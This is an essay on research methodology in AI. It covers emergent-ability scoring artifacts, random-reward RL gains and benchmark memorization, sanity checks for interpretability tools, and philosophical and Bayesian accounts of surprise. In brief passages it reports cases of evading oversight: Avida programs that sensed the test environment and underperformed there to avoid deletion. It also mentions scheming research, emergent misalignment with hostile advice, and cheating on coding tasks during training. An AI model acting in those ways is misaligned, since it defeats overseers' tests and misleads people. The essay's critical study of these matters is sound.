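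In one prominent example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested. If abilities really appear this suddenly, a slightly larger model could gain a dangerous skill without warning.

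### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right and the average number of wrong tokens are

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{wrong tokens}\approx L(1-p)$$

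The table shows both for an answer of 20 tokens.

| Probability that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so the score stays near zero and then jumps. A small test exaggerates the jump. With 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about 92% of the time, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

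Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real models are not independent, so they tested the idea on GPT-3. They had four versions of the model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact matching produced the familiar jump for answers of four or five digits, while counting wrong tokens produced smooth improvement. Only the scoring could explain the difference. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest version scored above chance under exact matching.

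Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the reported abilities. Over 92% of the abilities that a co-author of the 2022 paper had listed by hand appeared under just two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice. The multiple-choice rule gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If that probability rises from 0.24 to 0.28 while the best wrong option stays at 0.27, the score goes from 0 to 1. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared.

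Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that classify handwritten digits improve gradually with size. But if networks get credit only for classifying every digit in a set correctly, their scores jump at a certain size, which looks like an "emergent" ability.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among models that scored no better than chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

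### Jumps that survive a smoother score

The multiple-choice rule is a weaker explanation than exact matching, because a test averages over many questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the score of a model of size $s$ as

$$A_s=\mathbb{P}\{Z_s>\tau\}$$

where $Z_s$ is a hidden continuous score and $\tau$ is the threshold for a correct answer. Suppose the hidden score rises by 1 on average for every tenfold increase in size, and varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. Accuracy then climbs from about 2% to 98% while the model grows by a factor of 2.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the same climb takes a factor of 10,000. A threshold therefore produces a sudden jump only if most of the questions become solvable at about the same size, and that would be a fact about the model and the questions.

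*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance started to improve only when the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value. This was true of accuracy and of two measures that have no threshold, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. The remaining effect is more a bend in the curve than a leap, but it is still a problem for the view that smoother scores always remove the effect. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), discontinuities also remain on modular arithmetic, some translation tasks and questions about the periodic table.

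That survey also objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the range of a model family's scores by the median change from one size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is below the cutoff for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. The finding that few scoring rules produce emergence therefore depends partly on a strict definition. The comparisons that rescore the same outputs don't have this problem.

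In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition many times with different random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. To check whether exact matching had created the clusters, they switched to the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the clusters remained. This measure can't exaggerate small differences, because two runs that differ on it must differ by at least as much on some individual token. If the chance of ending up in the good cluster rises gradually with model size, a graph with one run per size could still show a sudden jump.

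*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes that appear together in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. Both results come from models much smaller than those in the original dispute. Nanda and colleagues' grokking network, whose test loss fell suddenly along with its errors, was also small.

For long arithmetic answers, the scoring explains the jump well. Someone who measured the accuracy per token in small models and extrapolated it could have predicted roughly when whole answers would start to come out right. The jump may still be important, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that choosing a metric also means deciding what counts as mastering a task. For multiple-choice exams and some other tasks, the scoring explains the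 jump at most partly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### Better math from random rewards

The models in the arithmetic experiments did improve, but less suddenly than their scores suggested. In other cases, the improvement itself is doubtful. Developers often train language models on math with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks the final results, giving correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

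*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse substitutes, down to a coin flip. A coin flip contains no information about math. Even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalized ones are then correct too. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba, improved greatly from its starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems.

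| The model gets a reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer it gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct ones did. But with Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, spurious rewards usually did nothing or made the models worse. Since the method appears to teach math but works on only one company's models, it is probably drawing on something those models already contain.

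Shao and colleagues suspected a habit they called code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output, since it had no way to run code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. In an untrained copy, forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit helps only models that are good at it.

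However, code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code to 95.6% would have added only about 10 points. The researchers tried rewarding wrong answers only when they contained no Python, and the gain on MATH-500 was just as large. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

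### How a coin flip can push in one direction

The training algorithm may explain why random rewards have any consistent effect. It limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With the usual setting, the algorithm stops raising the probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times.

Within those limits, random pushes up and down cancel out on average. Above the upper limit, the algorithm ignores upward pushes but still applies downward ones, so the probability tends to return to the permitted range. Below the lower limit, it does the opposite. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. But a token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction remains. Random rewards should therefore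 strengthen whatever the model already does with a probability above about 0.83, whether or not it is right.

When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, known as clipping, the consistent gain disappeared. Some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. This supports the clipping explanation, which is central to the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*. But clipping doesn't determine which confident behavior gets stronger, and code reasoning is only one candidate.

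### Memorized test questions

Another possible explanation is that the models had memorized the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. A model that had never seen a question might write a sensible ending but would rarely reproduce the real one word for word. The table shows how often the models reproduced the real ending.

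| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when shown only part of each question. On LiveMathBench, which was too new to be in its training data, that figure was 2%. This contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 questions and their solutions.

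To test whether leaked questions also explain the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. The researchers concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorized answers, and ruled out strong math skills alone as the explanation.

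The evidence that Qwen had memorized the questions is very strong, but this last experiment is less conclusive. A good control would differ from MATH-500 only in being new. These problems also differ in type. They are all long calculations, with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and the model almost never got one exactly right, so the researchers had to give partial credit. The unfamiliar type of problem might explain the failure of random rewards just as well. Wu and colleagues' own analysis suggests this, since the model was typically only about 50% sure of its tokens on the ten-step problems, where clipping has no consistent direction.

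A better comparison comes from AIME, an annual American math competition. On the 2024 questions, Shao and colleagues' random rewards added 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, which were written after all the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The two sets contain the same kind of problem, but Qwen could complete many of the 2024 questions from memory and none of the 2025 ones. This is suggestive but not proof, because each year has only 30 questions and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

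However, Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen's accuracy held up when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would have made a memorized answer wrong. But when they retold the problems with a different story, Qwen stopped using code. The model may have memorized ways of solving certain kinds of question as well as particular answers.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may not be an improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, and Wu and colleagues found that putting questions into the official chat format made it much less accurate. Much of the gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training it with random rewards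 did.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a training method should at least beat the original model given an ordinary prompt with a few examples. Otherwise, the training may have taught the model only how to handle the test's format.

### What the random rewards revealed

The explanations are compatible. Clipping could strengthen whatever behavior the model is already confident in, which might be writing code, recalling an answer or using the expected format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) regards the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It also cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a signal and reports gains in models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards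 mainly changes how widely a model spreads probability over possible tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside Qwen for the switch to stored answers that Wu and colleagues' explanation requires.

Researchers learned little from random rewards about how to teach math, but they did learn that Qwen tends to reason in code, is sensitive to prompts and had memorized test problems. The results also cast doubt on other findings. Shao and colleagues tried two published training methods that use very little correct information, one of which needs only a single solved problem. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed on other models.

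*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards as a tool to test what a model can achieve without any information about correctness. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string, so the prompt can bring out useful behavior even when the problem and the rewards are both meaningless. When two versions of the model trained on identical answers and rewards, one changed more than the other, so the effect of training depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

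### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers who use internal experiments to settle such questions have to trust their measuring tools. One popular tool is the saliency map, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map outlines the bird, the explanation looks convincing.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so they replaced the weights with random numbers, both in all the layers and in one layer at a time, and made the maps again. A map that still looks the same can't be showing what the network learned.

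A two-input network shows how a method can fail. Suppose the output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the trained weights are 2 and −1, and the image's two pixels have values 10 and 1. A map of the slopes is (2, −1). Replacing the trained weights with random weights of −0.5 and 1.5 changes the map to (−0.5, 1.5), and a different pixel stands out. But if a method multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, the maps are (20, −1) and (−5, 1.5). The bright pixel dominates both because the method has mixed the image into the explanation.

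Adebayo and colleagues also compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, much as Zhang and colleagues did to study memorization. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that depend on neither the network's weights nor its training data. Such a method works more like an edge detector, outlining the bird because it has edges, and the person looking at the map infers that the network relied on the bird.

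The check can itself mislead when a photograph contains a single object, because the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object when there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these images. Its map of the trained network highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from its map of the random network. Its earlier failure was partly due to the choice of images. This doesn't show that the method is reliable in general, since nobody knows what the correct map would be for ordinary photographs.

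### Dead salmon

Researchers have a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which helped OpenAI find the "toxic persona" feature. Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to inspect, so researchers often have another language model label each feature and then score how well the label predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not separate the features of a trained model from those of a model with random weights.

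A transformer with random weights still gives every word its own list of numbers, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever the word "owl" appears. The label "owl" would be accurate and get a high score, but it would describe the text, not anything the model had learned. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays a part in the model's reasoning. The "toxic persona" feature has better support, because altering it changed the model's behavior. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more broadly whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

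*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience demonstration in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and researchers test each one for activity. With 50,000 volumes and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 50 will seem active by chance, even in a dead brain. Schaeffer and colleagues had a similar worry about emergent abilities. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models, so a search through the combinations may turn up some jumps in score by chance.

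Neuroscientists can correct for the number of tests they run, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explaining networks is harder, because even a complete record of a computation doesn't determine a single explanation of it. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both arranged numbers on circles, so someone who saw only the circles could easily have picked the wrong algorithm. The paper therefore recommends treating every explanation as a statistical claim about causes and testing it against alternatives. A comparison with random weights rules out one alternative, that the method would have found the same thing in any network.

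### Checks worth making first

**A second metric** is usually the easiest check, because researchers can rescore outputs they already have. If a jump disappears when partial answers get credit, the model was improving all along. If the jump remains, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also varying the prompt, looking at separate groups of questions and searching for a mechanism inside the model.

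New test questions need to match the old ones in type and difficulty, as the two years of AIME questions roughly do. Otherwise, a lower score on them could mean either that the model had memorized the old questions or that the new ones are harder.

Testing a **second model family** would have shown early on that the gains from random rewards depend on what Qwen had already learned. Llama and OLMo differ from Qwen in too many ways to show which difference matters, but results on them can still refute the claim that a method works on language models in general. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends comparing every new method with a spurious reward. If a method adds 25 points and a random reward adds 21, only about 4 points can be attributed to the method.

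A random-weight control requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. It also works best on inputs the tool could get wrong, such as a photograph of two objects, only one of which determines the label.

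## Whether surprise tells us about the model or about the researcher

Even when controls rule out a measurement artifact, a result may have surprised people only because they had not worked out the consequences of what they already knew. Double descent, for example, follows from the mathematics of linear regression. Philosophers have debated a similar problem in comparing laboratory experiments with simulations, whose results follow from rules that people wrote, and their debate helps explain what a trained network can teach its makers. Bayes's rule addresses a separate question, how much a particular result should change anyone's beliefs.

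### Surprise and confoundment

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, compares two ways of studying an economy. An experimenter brings real people into a laboratory and watches how they trade or bargain under set rules. A modeler writes equations for imaginary people and works out what follows. Both may get unexpected results, but Morgan argues that only experiments can confound, or produce surprising results that existing theory can't explain. The modeler knows what went into the model, so she can trace even its strangest result back to her own assumptions.

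One of Morgan's examples is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Simple economic theory predicts that both will betray, but in experiments many people cooperate. Experimenters at first treat such behavior as an artifact and change the design to get rid of it. If it persists through many replications and subjects, they accept it as a real pattern and try to explain it. Such surprises are possible only if the subjects are free to do something the experimenter did not expect. Morgan argues that when the rules dictate what people do, the outcome can neither confirm nor refute a theory.

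She also thinks that experiments support stronger conclusions about the world than models do because they use the same materials as the world, such as real people rather than mathematical agents. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Rom Harré. A laboratory colony of fruit flies is a domesticated version of something in nature, so what scientists learn from it carries over fairly well. Other equipment helps to create things that never occur in the wild. Harré's example is bread, which requires mills and ovens. It is much harder to draw conclusions about nature from such things.

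### Simulations that surprise their makers

In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) replies that Morgan's distinction seems to depend on what researchers happen to know. If the difference between experiments and simulations depended only on that, the same study could be an experiment for one team and a simulation for another. Parke therefore identifies two sources of surprise in the thing under study.

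A surprising result can come from unexpected behavior that appears during the study or from a hidden mechanism that was there from the start. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, twelve populations of bacteria descended from a single cell, and after 10,000 generations the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold in three of them. Barbara McClintock found a mechanism that already existed when she studied the mottled patterns of maize and discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another.

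Simulations can contain both, according to Parke. In Avida, small self-copying programs compete for computer memory and evolve. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a test environment and deleted the mutant if the mutation had helped. The population kept evolving anyway, because some programs had developed a way to detect the test environment's inputs and escaped deletion by performing worse there. Parke's example of a hidden mechanism is Sugarscape, in which simulated agents look for the nearest rich patch of sugar, move there and eat it. These simple rules are enough to produce migrations and distributions of wealth that resemble those of real societies.

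Parke is right that people can write rules without knowing what they will produce, which is why they have to run the program. But running Sugarscape revealed a hidden mechanism that came from its written rules, while McClintock discovered one that nobody had written. Parke partly accepts this point, since she grants that material systems are better places to find mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals.

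Currie describes how experiments and simulations surprise people differently, without ranking the two methods. Experiments often do it by exposing people's ideas to new observations, while simulations often do it by spelling out different parts of what people know and putting them together.

### Surprise at a proof

A mathematical proof contains no new observations. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) quotes Wittgenstein on people who are surprised by what a proof demonstrates: "If you are surprised, then you have not understood it yet." Wittgenstein allowed surprise at the outcome of an experiment, but he took surprise at the end of a chain of deductions as a sign that something was still unclear to the reader.

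French and Murphy answer with Einstein's 1905 derivation of $E=mc^2$. The paper took only three pages, so the result was not surprising because the proof was too long to keep in mind. Physicists already knew of some relationship between mass and energy, and Hasenöhrl had derived $E=\tfrac{4}{3}mc^2$ in work on electromagnetic radiation. French and Murphy locate the surprise in the fact that such a relationship followed from general principles about space and time. The theory of relativity explains the result, but the electromagnetic theories of the day did not lead anyone to expect it from those principles. Whether a result confounds people therefore depends on which theory one compares it with.

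This is a good objection to Morgan's definition, but it works less well against Wittgenstein. French and Murphy quote the physicist Lise Meitner, who heard Einstein lecture in 1909 and remembered finding the result overwhelmingly new and surprising. She also recalled that she did not yet realize the full implications of relativity, which is what Wittgenstein's remark would suggest. The example shows that a lack of understanding can be worth discovering when a whole field shares it. Three decades later, Meitner and Otto Frisch used the formula to explain nuclear fission.

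### Where a trained network belongs

This debate was about laboratories, simulations and proofs, so applying it to neural networks extends it beyond the positions its participants defend.

Morgan thinks a model can't confound its maker because the maker knows what went into it and can explain the result in those terms. But the makers of a large language model have not read most of its training text, and even a complete record of its training would not tell them how it works. Although a trained network resembles a simulation in that it runs on a computer, people wrote its learning algorithm, and anyone with the same code, data and random starting point could in principle repeat its training exactly, Morgan's argument also requires the maker to be able to explain the result.

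The training data make the largest difference. Photographs and text come from the world and contain patterns that no engineer put there on purpose. So when Ilyas and colleagues found that networks could learn from alterations people can't see, they discovered something about photographs as well as networks. In the grokking experiments, however, researchers generated every example from a rule they already knew. The rotation algorithm follows from that rule, the network's design and the training procedure, so finding it was more like working out what Sugarscape's rules can do.

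Networks can also have the freedom that Morgan requires of experimental subjects. Zhang and colleagues' networks could have failed to fit random labels, as intuition suggested they would, so their success was informative. A network has less of this freedom when researchers train it to do what they then test for. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o confounded researchers with its advice on marriage, but not with the insecure code it wrote.

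Parke points out that scientists rarely study exactly the thing they want to know about. Researchers who test GPT-4o to learn about GPT-4o are an exception. More often, researchers study one network hoping to learn about others, and then Harré's distinction matters. A small transformer may be a domesticated version of a large one. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code is more like a loaf of bread, since ordinary development might never produce it. It therefore matters that cheating on coding tasks during training at Anthropic had an effect similar to that of the fine-tuning.

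Trained networks can therefore confound people in Morgan's sense, but few of the famous results still do. The closest is the link between insecure code and hostility, which remains largely unexplained.

### Expectations people should have had

People can be surprised without having good reason to be. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman imagine someone who walks home on her birthday and sees her friends' bicycles outside her building. She ought to expect a party. If she does not, the party will surprise her, but her surprise will not be "fitting", their term for a reaction that its object merits. On their view, a fact is surprising to a person only if she did not expect it and was right not to. By this standard, double descent should not have surprised anyone who knew the papers from around 1990.

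Surprise can also be reasonable when the surprising thing has not happened. Baras and Na'aman describe a traveler in a distant country who mistakes a stranger for an acquaintance because the two look exactly alike. They call her surprise warranted, because she has good evidence, but not fitting. Researchers are in the same position when a result is an artifact. Those who saw GPT-3's arithmetic scores jump had good evidence of a sudden new ability, but the jump came from how the answers were scored.

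Many improbable facts surprise nobody, such as the exact number of specks of dust on a desk. Baras and Na'aman conclude that a surprising fact must also be significant to the person, whether personally, morally or aesthetically. On their account, a chatbot's suggestion to hire a hitman could be more surprising because it is morally alarming, but the alarm doesn't make it better evidence for any theory of fine-tuning.

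### Surprising results and informative ones

Bayes's rule makes this difference precise. Let $H$ be the claim that a model has a certain property, and $E$ a positive result in an experiment that looks for it. After a positive result, the probability of the claim is

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose researchers give a prior probability of 0.05 to the claim that a model has some property. Their experiment has a 0.8 chance of a positive result if the model has the property and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of the claim to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0475), or about 0.46. The claim is now about nine times as probable as before, but still slightly more likely to be false than true.

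If an artifact raises the chance of a positive result in a model without the property to 0.4, the same result raises the probability of the claim only to 0.10. A researcher who doesn't know about the artifact will be just as surprised as if there were no artifact.

| Evidence | Chance if the model has the property | Chance if it doesn't | Probability of the claim afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
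| One positive result, with an artifact | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Two independent positive results | 0.8 each | 0.05 each | 0.93 |
| An exact score that is equally likely either way | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.05 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is 16 in the first row and 2 in the second. The last row shows that a very improbable result can be uninformative. On a test of 1,000 questions, even a model with a true accuracy of 63.7% has a less than 3% chance of getting exactly 637 right. The positive result in the first row was more probable, with a chance of almost 9% before the experiment. But if the score of 637 is equally likely with and without the property, the ratio is 1 and the score is not evidence either way.

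*Advancing Science by Designing for Surprise* cites Claude Shannon's information theory to support the view that only surprises carry new information. In Shannon's sense, an improbable message carries more information, but that information is about which message arrived and need not bear on the researcher's question.

A result that people half expect can be as informative as a surprising one. After the first positive result, an independent replication has about a 39% chance of also being positive, so a second success is far less surprising than the first. Yet each success multiplies the odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by 16. The second raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.46 to 0.93. If the replication fails, the probability drops to 0.15.

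This assumes that the two experiments can't share a flaw. If both teams use the same leaked test questions, the flaw may produce the result again whether or not the model has the property, and the second success adds little or no evidence. Even when an artifact operates independently each time, ruling it out by replication can take many experiments. With a ratio of 2, it takes eight positive results to reach a probability of 0.93, compared with two at a ratio of 16. Researchers who suspect an artifact therefore gain more from a control that removes it than from several repetitions.

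### How well experts predict results

The prior of 0.05 has to come from somebody's judgment. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this kind of judgment by showing experts pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asking which had done better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, the 25 experts were right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A language model the team fine-tuned on earlier results was right about 64% of the time.

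If experts do no better than chance on a question, results will often contradict them. Their surprise means more if they gave probabilities beforehand and the things they call improbable usually don't happen. Suppose instead that 30% of the claims to which experts give a probability of 0.05 turn out to be true. One positive result with a likelihood ratio of 16 then raises the probability of such a claim from 0.3 to 0.87. The claim is more credible than the experts think, and much of their surprise came from a bad estimate.

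The fine-tuned model's success suggests that some of the outcomes were predictable from earlier work. By Baras and Na'aman's standard, people who knew that work well should perhaps have expected them. But choosing between two methods is a narrow prediction, because the difference may be only a few points. The experts whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publishing *Emergent Misalignment* judged something much stranger. People can be bad at ranking methods and still be right that fine-tuning on code usually doesn't change a model's political views.

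### Which results people hear about

Readers learn about only some of the experiments that researchers run, and surprise may affect which ones. *Advancing Science by Designing for Surprise* cites analyses in which papers that combined topics and fields in the most surprising ways were roughly five times as likely to be heavily cited. These analyses measured unusual combinations rather than unexpected results, so they are only indirect evidence that surprising findings get more attention.

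A small calculation shows why such attention would be a problem. Suppose ten teams independently test a model for a property it doesn't have, and each has a 0.05 chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them gets a positive result is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

This is the same false positive rate that the artifact produced. A reader who hears only that somebody succeeded should raise the probability of the claim from 0.05 to about 0.12, not to 0.46. The same is true if one team makes ten independent attempts and reports only the one that worked.

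Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before researchers see the data, they file a dated plan with their hypothesis and their planned tests and analysis. Readers can then see how many attempts a result comes from and what the researchers expected. Betley and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They fixed 48 further questions in advance, and these drew far fewer misaligned answers than the eight they had selected.

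A registered plan can't include a discovery that nobody foresaw, so if Betley had kept strictly to one, he might never have asked the question that revealed emergent misalignment. Parke thinks surprise is very useful in exploratory research, but that good inferences in a strict test of a hypothesis depend on eliminating sources of surprise, which is partly what controls are for. This suggests that a team could explore freely and register only the follow-up. Varma and colleagues' successful prediction of ungrokking shows how valuable such a follow-up can be.

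*Advancing Science by Designing for Surprise* recommends that scientists choose their questions and audiences with surprise in mind. In its example, two graduate students have identical experiments, data and findings, but one writes for the subfield that expected the findings and the other for an equally relevant field that did not. The paper argues that the second student contributes more because more people update their beliefs.

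The essay considers the objection that researchers might then select findings and audiences just because they produce surprise. Its answer is that stronger claims of surprise need stronger evidence, ideally from independent methods, varied datasets and distant research groups. This agrees with the calculation above, where an independent replication is as strong evidence as the original result. But this doesn't account for unreported failed attempts, and rewarding surprise gives researchers a reason to keep trying until they get a surprising result. Choosing a different audience changes only the prior. Readers who start at 0.05 will change their minds more than readers who start at 0.9, but the experiment multiplies the odds by the same factor for both.

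### Anecdotes about models

Readers often see a striking conversation with a model only because somebody picked it out of many. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticize this kind of evidence in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare the field with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language, and argue that ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory.

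In one famous story, a chimpanzee named Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. To tell which, we would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, but people are less likely to report those combinations.

Transcripts from language models raise the same problem. If a model gives an alarming answer by accident once in a thousand conversations, a researcher who reads a thousand of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Some claims arguably need very few examples. Betley argued that this was true of the claim that emergent misalignment exists, and his case was strong because readers could compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the original GPT-4o. Without such a comparison, an alarming answer shows what a model can produce,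 but not whether a particular kind of training caused it.

### Automated searches for surprising behavior

Researchers have begun to hand the search for surprises to language models. Mechanist, a system that Wang and colleagues described in August 2026, has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, checking the results and deciding what to revise. In its case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could use a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 experimental methods. People supplied the topic and the criteria for success.

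One of its findings extends subliminal learning to pictures. A teacher model with a preference for bananas generated pictures of fruit, and GPT-5.4 removed every picture it identified as showing a banana. Apples made up half of what remained. When asked for its favorite fruit, a student trained on these pictures drew a banana 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a student trained on pictures from an ordinary teacher. This control makes it unlikely that fruit pictures from any teacher would have had the same effect. However, each condition had only three training runs, and the pictures that passed GPT-5.4's filter could still contain visible hints of the preference, as some filtered answers did in phantom transfer.

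Mechanist's work on false beliefs includes stronger tests. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. A model may confuse what James believes with what is true. In the small language model Pythia-1B, Mechanist switched off one attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer. Accuracy on questions about the person's belief fell from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Switching off random heads had little effect, so general damage to the model can't explain the pattern.

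To measure Mechanist's reliability, Wang and colleagues gave it claims from 16 recent papers, without the papers themselves, and had it design and run experiments to test them. Three human experts scored the work. Mechanist's average scores ranged from 83% for experimental design to 92% for execution, about 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. It scored lower on safety topics, at 67%.

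Claims in published papers have usually passed at least one test already, so these scores are better evidence of how well the system tests claims that are probably true than of how often it would endorse a false one. Including claims known to be false would have measured that error rate directly. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate new hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, but a hypothesis can score well on all three and still be wrong.

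An automated system can test so many ideas that even a low rate of false positives becomes a problem. With the earlier numbers, 1,000 unlikely hypotheses would produce about 40 true discoveries and 48 false ones. Independently replicating each discovery once would leave about 32 true and 2 false. Easy replication may therefore be the most useful thing such systems offer, and Mechanist's verification agent checks whether supported conclusions hold up with other methods, datasets or models.

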